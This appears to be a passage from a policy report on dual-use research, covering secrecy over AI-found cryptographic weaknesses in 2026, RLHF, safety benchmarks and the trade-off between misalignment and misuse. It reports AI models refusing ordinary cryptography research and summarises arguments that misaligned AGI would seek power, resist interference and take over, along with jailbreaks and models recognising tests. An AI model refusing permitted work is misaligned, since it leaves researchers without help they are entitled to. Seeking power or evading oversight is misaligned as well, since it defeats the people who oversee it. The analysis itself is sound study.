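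The opposite error occurs when any one holder can stop a release. If a safe and useful result needs the consent of all ten teams, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one cautious team will block it about 65% of the time. Rules between these extremes do much better:

| Teams (out of ten) that must agree to publish | Chance that a dangerous result gets out | Chance that a safe result stays blocked |
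|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost none |
| 3 | 7% | Almost none |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 8 | Almost none | 7% |
| 10 | Almost none | 65% |

The figures hold only if the teams make their mistakes independently, but researchers who read the same papers often share a wrong assumption. If all ten teams were always right or wrong together, the chance of a wrong release would be 10% under every rule, so voting would not reduce it.

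Bostrom and colleagues suggest that teams holding the result talk to each other before any of them acts. A team that can't do this should consider that being the only one in favour of publishing would suggest its estimate is too high. In the example, each team would have to cut its chance of error to about 1% to reduce the overall risk to 10%. A team could also defer to what it thinks the whole group would decide. All of this is difficult for a team that doesn't know who else has the result, which is common when everyone is keeping it secret.

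In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the United States and France not to publish experiments on whether a splitting uranium atom releases more neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and then the Americans did too. Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American journals began sending papers on fission to a shared committee. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

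### Two precedents for outside review

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. In the 1970s academics began publishing serious work on cryptography, the design of codes, and the agency worried that foreign governments would learn from it. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that authors who published with it might be breaking export law. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

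The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Some researchers took part, and the agency seldom asked for changes. The arrangement faded as the field grew, and we know of no important line of public research that it stopped. It also depended on everyone who had a copy of a paper agreeing to withhold it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on ciphers that ran quickly in ordinary software. Xerox agreed, but somebody with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. Other researchers could then study Merkle's designs, and later found weaknesses in one.

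The bird flu case began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. In January 2012 the researchers and others in their field announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year.

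In March the board looked at revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revised papers explained the danger more clearly, including that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died from it. The board also heard that the findings could help people watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds. Nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June, Fouchier's after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

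Neither publication has led to a known attack, but this is weak evidence that publishing was safe, because serious attacks with engineered viruses or new codebreaking methods would be rare or secret. The cases are better evidence about procedure. The flu advisers saw the work only after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his at a conference, so the most they could do was edit the papers. Their redaction also depended on having a system for sharing the secret details, and no such system existed.

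### What review at AI conferences has changed

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers could in principle act as a check. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, including possible harms. It replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Technical reviewers can also refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the people running the conference.

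Most of the evidence concerns what authors wrote. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, sorted the harms and remedies mentioned in a sample of the 2020 statements. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all of that year's papers and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. These studies show how researchers discuss harm when required to, but not whether writing the statement led anyone to withhold code or change a project. Happe and Cito's audit of AI hacking papers is discouraging on that point, since fewer than a quarter of the papers that acknowledged misuse reported a concrete countermeasure.

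Conference review also comes late. By then the work is finished and many authors have already posted their paper online, so a rejection denies them a publication but does not keep the work from the public.

The evidence for review before the work begins is slightly better. Before receiving money from an AI grant programme at Stanford University, applicants had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) covers the first 41 proposals, and 58% of the researchers surveyed said that the process had influenced the design of their project. The researchers depended on the grant and so had a reason to speak well of its conditions, but the question was at least about a change in the research.

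Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, think review will keep failing until reviewers have binding power. They propose that universities, funders and others set up committees that can veto the transfer and use of research, but not inquiry or publication. People from the communities most exposed to military and surveillance systems would hold real power on these committees. A committee could use its veto only under conditions fixed in advance, such as a credible plan to use the research in weapons, and researchers could appeal. The veto could stop a university from handing a private system to an arms company, but it would do little about a system whose code was already public.

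They support the proposal with a mathematical model, which is less helpful than it looks. Without a veto, each institution chooses a level of restraint $r$, between 0 and 1, to maximise

$$\beta(1-r)\bar r + \gamma r - \kappa r^2.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average restraint of an institution's competitors, $\beta$ is the advantage of taking military money, $\gamma$ is the gain in reputation from holding back, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for holding back. If all institutions choose alike, they settle at $r = \gamma/(\beta + 2\kappa)$, which is 0.15 with the paper's default values. With a veto, $r$ equals whatever level the committee enforces. Because the model assumes that the veto works, it isn't evidence that a real veto would. Sahoo and colleagues recognise that hostile interests might capture a real committee, and they call for studies of actual veto decisions.

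### The cryptography case of 2026

In 2026 the NSA again became involved in what researchers could publish about codes, this time because AI models had become good at breaking them.

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and check the bank's identity. The security of this cryptography depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, an older system, relies on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and can use shorter keys. Much of the internet uses one 256-bit version, P-256. A large quantum computer could break both systems, so the US standards agency, NIST, has been issuing post-quantum standards since 2024. The main ones use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

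Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other is an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share the same key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

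Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, explained that the HAWK attack roughly halves the scheme's bits of security. Breaking a scheme with $n$ bits of security should take about $2^n$ steps, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would cut the number of steps by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Doubling the key size would repair HAWK in theory, but larger keys would remove much of the efficiency that was its whole appeal.

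Anthropic could publish these results without endangering anyone, and publication allowed outsiders to check them. According to The Hacker News (2026), two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that one of the results was correct, and HAWK's designers helped verify the attack on their scheme.

Over the summer and autumn, AI companies were talking privately with the government. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, summarises an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared that China might steal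 it.

Anthropic's pause began in October, and Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News. The report relies on anonymous sources, and neither company commented. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*.

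Anthropic also had a new result about lattices, which it handled more openly. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that the company first shared the result privately with several cryptographers, but rumours spread before it was ready to publish. On 26 November, *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A website then appeared for a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, listing well-known cryptographers and promising a statement. People took the group's existence as a sign of disaster, much as Flyorov had drawn conclusions from American silence.

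Anthropic published the result on 30 November, after also showing it to the US government. The review group found that the attack would need more computation than known attacks, which are already impractical. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, Anthropic agreed that the result had no practical consequences for current systems, but said it lowered long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes them efficient.

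On 2 December, the NSA told the owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other government offices added that these advances did not present an immediate and widespread threat. The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

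Experts tried to work out the rest from the NSA's technical guidance. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, because the agency told operators to look for them but still allowed larger curves and RSA in some places. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency had already preferred the same alternatives in its 2025 guidance. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which had been briefed, gave broader advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

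In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

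The published and undisclosed findings therefore differ in what they affect and in what outsiders can check:

| Finding | What it weakens | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack, July | A proposed signature scheme that nobody had deployed | The full method |
| AES attack, July | A version of AES weaker than the one in use | The full method |
| Lattice result, November | Long-term confidence in some lattice problems, but no system in use | The full method, with an independent assessment |
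| Undisclosed weaknesses | Some cryptography in use, probably including elliptic curves | Almost nothing |

Between 6 and 8 December, the argument moved from publication to research. Geo News carried a Reuters report that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive AI-assisted cryptography, limits on what commercial AI users could do, and a first look for itself at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) records what followed. On 8 December Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, might be reserved for government institutions. The NSA denied that it wanted to slow technological progress and described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies. Anthropic, meanwhile, barred its customers from using Claude to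 find new ways to break widely used cryptography.

### Whether secrecy buys enough time

The companies and the government want time to replace the weakened systems before attackers learn how to break them. Secrecy suits this case better than most because the replacement already exists. Engineers can install a post-quantum standard without knowing how anyone broke the old one, so withholding the method hardly hinders them. The flu advisers had a harder decision, because the health officials they wanted to help needed some of the details they wanted to remove.

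Some defenders need more time than others. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, at most about seven months after their statement. Matishak and Martin report that a June order gave US government agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. NIST has since promised a faster timetable.

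Open-weight models, however, have recently trailed the best public ones by two to seven months, and one of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Rivals may need longer in this case, because the companies found the weaknesses with unreleased models and an actual attack may take a lot of computing. Even if rivals took a year to catch up, secrecy might last until the companies finished their own migration, but it would end long before the government finished its own.

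Secrecy also can't protect everything in the meantime. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Keeping the method secret only delays when they can read it, and moving to new standards doesn't protect messages already recorded. The extra months help more with information that soon goes out of date, and with digital signatures, which an attacker has to forge while people still rely on the old system.

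Withholding the names of the affected algorithms is harder to defend. It may keep attackers from knowing where to concentrate, but engineers need the names to decide what to replace first. If Valsorda is right, for instance, an organisation that can't install the new standards yet could use larger curves or RSA for a while, but that might not help if Cloudflare's advice is right. By 7 December, leaks had also given attackers a fairly good hint, while engineers still had no official answer. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was at first surprised by the agency's urgency, because post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. Within two days of the notice he had added that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" for weaknesses that may still be impractical to exploit. Grubbs notes that the *New York Times* also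 identified elliptic curves as an area of concern on 7 December.

### Whether others will find it anyway

Schneier wants the findings published. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Wall Street Journal* story, says he thinks other researchers will probably reproduce them soon with unrestricted AI, and may already have done so. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who has worked at Apple and Cloudflare, accepts in the same account that others might reproduce the work, but thinks temporary secrecy still gives defenders useful time.

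The best public evidence for rediscovery is that Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses, although they haven't disclosed whether these were the same ones. Green's analysis of the HAWK attack also supports it. The attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. It mostly combined tools that specialists already knew but had not put together, and a model that can try many combinations might do so quickly.

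None of this refutes Sullivan. Rediscovery in six months is a good argument against keeping a method secret for ten years, but not against keeping it secret for six months. Rediscovery does mean that the companies, whose statement gives no publication date, should set one now, since the benefit of secrecy shrinks over time and its drawbacks don't.

### Whether anyone can check the claims

Secrecy also prevents ordinary scientific checking. After rumours about the lattice result caused panic, Anthropic published the work, and independent cryptographers showed that current systems were safe. Outside experts could not correct rumours about the undisclosed weaknesses in this way. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes engineers and officials relying on scraps of information from people who might or might not have inside knowledge. He fears a rushed and expensive upgrade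 that could knock out important systems. The price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply after the NSA's notice.

At least some people have checked the findings. British officials confirmed that the discovery exists, and Soghoian understands that some outside experts know the details but have had to promise secrecy. So the public has to trust a small group, most of whom either made the discovery or work for a government. This may be good enough for the decision to migrate to post-quantum standards, since that was already the plan. It is less satisfactory for the claim that there is no immediate threat, because a bank or a hospital will use that claim to decide how long it can wait.

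The NSA is particularly hard to trust because one of its two main jobs is breaking codes. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives two past examples. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which the government would hold spare keys. Matt Blaze, an outside computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. Later the NSA influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST withdrew after leaked documents revealed the NSA's efforts to weaken cryptography.

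These are good reasons to want outside experts involved, but they don't show that the agency is acting in bad faith now. In December it told everyone to stop using weak codes, which suggests that it isn't trying to keep exploiting them. The proposed first look at new findings is more worrying, because the NSA could use each weakness before telling anyone else, and nobody outside would know for how long. Soghoian points out that the government's existing process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions.

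### Whether to restrict the research as well as the results

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes two policies that people often conflated in the December argument. She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time. But she opposes slowing the research that leads to such discoveries, because people trust a cryptographic system only after experts have spent years trying to break it, and adversaries abroad would continue their research anyway. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, although her argument doesn't depend on that.

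Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser approvingly in their joint statement, but they also used it to announce safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies had reportedly paused their own research. They may have good reasons to treat their own staff differently from anonymous customers, but anyone who accepts her argument should want a way for legitimate researchers to continue.

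Grubbs says many researchers have already lost the models' help. Colleagues have told him that the models now refuse to assist with ordinary academic work that they would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic's new rules apply even to customers whose identity and purpose it has verified, and the company admits that the rules may block harmless work in number theory and the design of new codes. It expects them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on one of its models.

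That figure amounts to fewer than 60 sessions in a million, but very few Claude users are cryptographers, so the rules could block a large part of the field's work and still affect a tiny share of sessions. To show how much the rules affect cryptographers, Anthropic would have to publish the share of their requests that it refuses. Grubbs's evidence is also thin, since it consists of reports from colleagues over a few days. He may be right that restrictions could strangle independent cryptography, but his prediction is about the effect over many years, and the NSA's rules are still only proposals.

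The practical drawbacks are easier to see. One of Reuters' sources estimated that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work. Requiring security clearances would exclude many foreign researchers, some of whom might lose access to their own results. Grubbs argues that smaller companies would find it harder than Google to negotiate an exception. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

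Central control would solve part of the problem that Bostrom and colleagues describe, because an American company could no longer release a finding just because its own assessment of the risk was optimistic. But it would not bind a laboratory in China, and one agency could block safe work by mistake. An author who thought the NSA was wrong could publish anyway under the voluntary system of 1981, whereas the reported proposals might prevent a researcher without a clearance from even starting the work.

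The restrictions also come at a bad time. Governments and companies are urging a move to post-quantum standards, most of which are based on lattices. Anthropic's November result gave a small reason to be less confident in some of them, and its rules now stop customers from using Claude to look for attacks on the new standards too. If these standards have a serious flaw, it would be much better for public researchers to find it before the migration is complete.

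## Safety research that also adds capability or helps misuse

Like the search for weaknesses in codes, research on making AI safe can do harm. It can make AI systems more useful, which attracts money and speeds up the development of more dangerous ones. It can also make a system more obedient to whoever controls it, including someone who wants to do harm.

### Whether training from human feedback did more for safety or for products

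In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a safety project, and in 2023 he defended it against people who thought it had done more harm than good. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes his description of it as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems. Most practical plans for alignment, or getting an AI system to do what people want, rely on people judging the system's behaviour. Before 2017 many researchers thought this would take too much human labour. Once RLHF worked, they could study what goes wrong with it,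 such as a model learning to mislead its judges. They could also build on it with proposals such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's older GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and that it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

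Christiano gave RLHF much less of the credit. He had seen comparisons suggesting that it was only modestly better than training a model on examples of good answers. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, and it ran on a much better model than the original GPT-3, an improvement few people had yet noticed.

Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their argument suggests. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion estimate was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later, and Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. All of these figures are guesses. The most helpful evidence would come from a chatbot trained only on examples and released in the same way as ChatGPT.

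Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka thought this showed that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. Others answered that Microsoft had probably used poor training examples, which would make Bing a bad test of that claim.

The dispute also depends on whether others would have done the work anyway. Habryka complained that safety researchers contradicted themselves by telling him that their RLHF work was valuable because others might not do it, and also that it did little harm because others would. Christiano answered that safety researchers developed RLHF before it was worth much commercially, and that companies would have developed it themselves once it was. If so, the early start helped safety research for several years but hardly helped products.

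However, Christiano admitted that he had expected the follow-up work, such as debate, to give interesting results on models about 100 times smaller than it actually needed. Researchers could make little use of part of their head start, so it was worth less than he had hoped.

Christiano also argued that if researchers avoid making AI useful, people will underestimate it for longer and then invest more suddenly when they see what it can do. This argument doesn't depend on who would have invented RLHF. He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones. On this view, the weeks of safety research lost because of ChatGPT in 2022 were less valuable than weeks just before a dangerous system arrives.

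### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

A company can also present ordinary improvements as safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common sense. They put the standardised scores in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and reduced each row to one number:

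$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

Here $PC_1$, the first principal component, is the weighting of the tests that best separates the models. It captured about 71% of the variation in their scores. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by the resulting score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%. The table shows some of the results, with a higher benchmark score always meaning a safer model.

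| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on scalable oversight (GPQA) | 78% |
| Avoiding bias when a question is ambiguous (BBQ) | −37% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round safeguards | −28% to −43% |
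| Not repeating the user's opinions back to them | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that would help make biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general ability or the computing power used in training. A company can raise its scores on these by training a bigger model. The benchmarks at the bottom of the table measure problems that tend to get worse as models improve, so those problems need separate work.

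It was hard to tell beforehand which kind a benchmark would be. For example, a well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

$$E[(p-c)^2] + E[p(1-p)],$$

where $c$ is the model's stated confidence, $p$ is how often it is right at that confidence, and lower is better. Suppose one model always claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But the second part is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other, so the more accurate model seems better calibrated. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure based on the first part alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

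These correlations show how capability affects safety scores, but they don't measure how much safety research adds to capability, which was the issue with RLHF. Researchers can also control for capability by comparing the same model with and without a safety method. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that researchers often drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular.

The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the measurements as training methods change. Later evidence fits the finding on jailbreaks. GLM-5.3 was strong at hacking, but Fasano and colleagues easily got past its safeguards. High safety scores have become harder to trust because more models can now recognise a test.

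Alignment benchmarks such as MT-Bench mostly measure how useful people find a model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, suspect that the word "alignment" can also mislead. Leading companies define it broadly, often as AI that follows human goals in general, but in practice alignment techniques can give control to particular people.

### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

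Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present the problem as a possible dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that is better than humans at practically all intellectual work, a stricter definition than Google DeepMind's. They also assume that AGI pursues goals and could overpower humanity.

A misaligned system may take over, because power and resources help with almost any goal, so it would have a reason to seize them and to stop people from interfering. If the system is aligned, the people it obeys could use it to take over or to do other harm. Such misuse is much harder with a misaligned system, because nobody can rely on it to carry out a plan.

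Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer two objections to the takeover argument. One comes from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who doubts that extreme power is usually more useful than a moderate amount, because a takeover would have drawbacks and a system might do better by working directly on its task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a vastly superior system, and that a goal without limits, such as maximising pleasure, always leaves a use for more resources. They add that the system could do its task and seek power at the same time.

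The other objection is that training may produce a set of habits for different situations, with no single goal behind them. The reply is that a system worth calling AGI could probably plan, and would then recognize that power is useful. Even a system that didn't plan could learn power-seeking habits if they had worked in training.

Both replies are weaker for less capable systems. A takeover is easy only if the system is far stronger than everyone who might resist, and a system with short-term goals or limited planning has less reason to try. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that such systems might be less dangerous. They tell readers who doubt the takeover argument to treat the paper's conclusions as conditional on it.

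Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also find a gap in the misuse argument. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that aligned AGI is dangerous by definition, because it does whatever its operators want. But a system could instead be aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, leaving nobody outside the group for it to harm. Alignment can also be partial, or fixed to the goals people have now, and a system with fixed goals is less useful for a long criminal plan than one that keeps following its owner's wishes as they change. They conclude that there is a trade-off, whose size depends on the alignment techniques used, but not a strict dilemma.

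They think these techniques probably increase the risk of misuse:

- **Training from feedback**, including RLHF. It makes a model more helpful and honest, which also helps a user who wants dangerous information. Developers train the model to refuse such requests too, but a small amount of further training can undo this.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it. The same method can make a model more honest or more deceptive.
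- **Corrigibility**, or designing a system so that people can correct it. Whoever gains control of the system can then redirect it to a different purpose.

The risk also depends on who can use each technique. Anyone who can prompt a model can try to jailbreak it, but RLHF requires the ability to train it further. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which only the developer has unless the weights are open or stolen. The people who build a system are therefore in the best position to misuse it, and a government could force them to do so.

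Robustness research may avoid the trade-off because it tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile, without giving anyone a new way to choose that behaviour. But a perfectly robust system with bad goals would be hard to correct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see promise in AI control, which uses monitoring and other limits to prevent harm from a system that may be working against its developer. Less competition between companies, outside risk assessments and clearer legal liability could reduce both risks.

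The argument becomes less certain when AGI has goals of its own. If such a system wanted to resist misuse, its superior abilities might let it succeed. A more passive system could not resist, but would probably also be less likely to take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off may already exist for today's AI, with milder consequences. For example, a model that couldn't follow instructions would have been little use to the hacker who automated most of an intrusion in 2025.

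Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare an aligned system with one that nobody can control, but a researcher usually decides only whether to improve control a little. RLHF is already public, and anyone with an open-weight model can use it. A paper that makes it slightly cheaper adds little to misuse, while a technique that gives much finer control could add a lot. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want every technical paper on alignment to include a short assessment of dual-use risk, but they don't recommend giving up alignment research. Happe and Cito's audit gives reason to doubt that these assessments alone would change much.

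### Rules for choosing a project

The oldest proposed rule is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. Bostrom (2002) proposed it in *Existential Risks* for technologies that could threaten humanity's survival. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a much earlier example in ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacks impractical.

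*Differential technology development preprint on the concept* applies the rule to work that makes a dangerous technology safer, and also to defensive technologies, which reduce a danger without changing its source, and substitutes, which provide similar benefits with less risk. A tool that repairs software flaws before an AI model can exploit them is defensive. A narrow medical model could be a substitute for a general one that can also explain how to make weapons.

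Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, say that the approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and affect when it arrives. They think both are sometimes possible, and give low-emission technology as an example. An individual researcher can often help a protective technology arrive sooner by working on it. Slowing dangerous work is much harder because it may need more coordination than people can achieve, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out.

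Protective technology may also fail to keep up with threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic because dangerous abilities would eventually reach terrorists. The threat of retaliation may not deter them, so defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but a weaker reason to avoid defensive projects, since even the pessimists expect them to prevent some harm.

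*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a harmful technology that becomes safe at a rate $\lambda(l,t)$, which depends on the time $t$ and on how widely people use the technology, $l$. The rate stays the same or falls as use grows, because large-scale harm is harder to fix. Slow expansion therefore gives protective work more time and can make it more effective. This is compatible with Christiano's view that researchers need advanced systems to study, if developers give researchers those systems before releasing them widely.

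#### Comparing the gain in safety with the gain in capability

Ren and colleagues want safety research to improve safety disproportionately, compared with what ordinary progress would bring. They don't give a formula for a single project, but their method suggests one. Suppose that across existing models, each extra point of capability comes with $b$ extra points on a safety benchmark. If a technique raises the safety score by $\Delta S$ and capability by $\Delta C$, the safety gain beyond the usual trend is

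$$\Delta S - b\,\Delta C.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b$ is 0.5. A technique that adds six points of safety and ten of capability beats the trend by only one point, while a second technique that adds six and two beats it by five. Dividing safety by capability can mislead, because a trivial technique that adds one point of safety and 0.1 of capability has a ratio of ten, while the much more useful second technique has a ratio of three.

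Either calculation is easier to make after a project than before it. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments about a research area poorly predicted the measured correlations. Benchmarks also don't measure effects on investment. If Habryka was right about ChatGPT, much of the harm from RLHF came from a popular product, and testing the model's mathematics would not have detected that harm.

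Christiano thinks the capability gain from safety research will usually be a small part of total progress, because few people do safety research and they aren't trying to speed up progress. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite estimates that safety accounts for at most 2% of AI publications. That supports a mild presumption in favour of safety projects, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their influence, since one method can spread through a whole industry, as RLHF did.

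#### Keeping research private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, adopted a stricter rule. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Nate Soares, its main author, explained that MIRI couldn't tell where its theoretical work would lead. The work might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower limit for each number in a calculation. Users can see how large the error could be, but their computers don't get faster, so publishing the work would be harmless. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of methods that can. He added that this worry matters less if AGI is close, because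 a new theory would have little time to affect how companies build it.

Critics usually object that secrecy slows safety work, and MIRI accepted much of this objection. It expected to have more trouble recruiting people and raising money, to get less outside criticism, and to help other safety researchers less. But it also thought secrecy would speed up its own work. Its researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep everything private, though this isn't evidence about the quality of their results.

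Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the main private project had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he didn't blame secrecy. One failed project can't show that the secrecy policy was wrong, especially when the project was so ambitious. But because the work was private, outside researchers couldn't look for flaws or learn what to avoid. MIRI has since prioritized policy and communication over research.

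### Whether to publish an interpretability method

Interpretability is the study of how AI models work internally. Suppose a researcher finds a way to tell, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model represents its own answer as true. A developer could use this method to catch a misaligned model giving false answers that human reviewers would accept.

The principle of differential technological development supports this project, because the method detects a danger without making the model more capable. If the method were published, other developers could use it and outside researchers could look for cases in which it fails. That is a specific safety benefit, so even MIRI's rule might allow publication.

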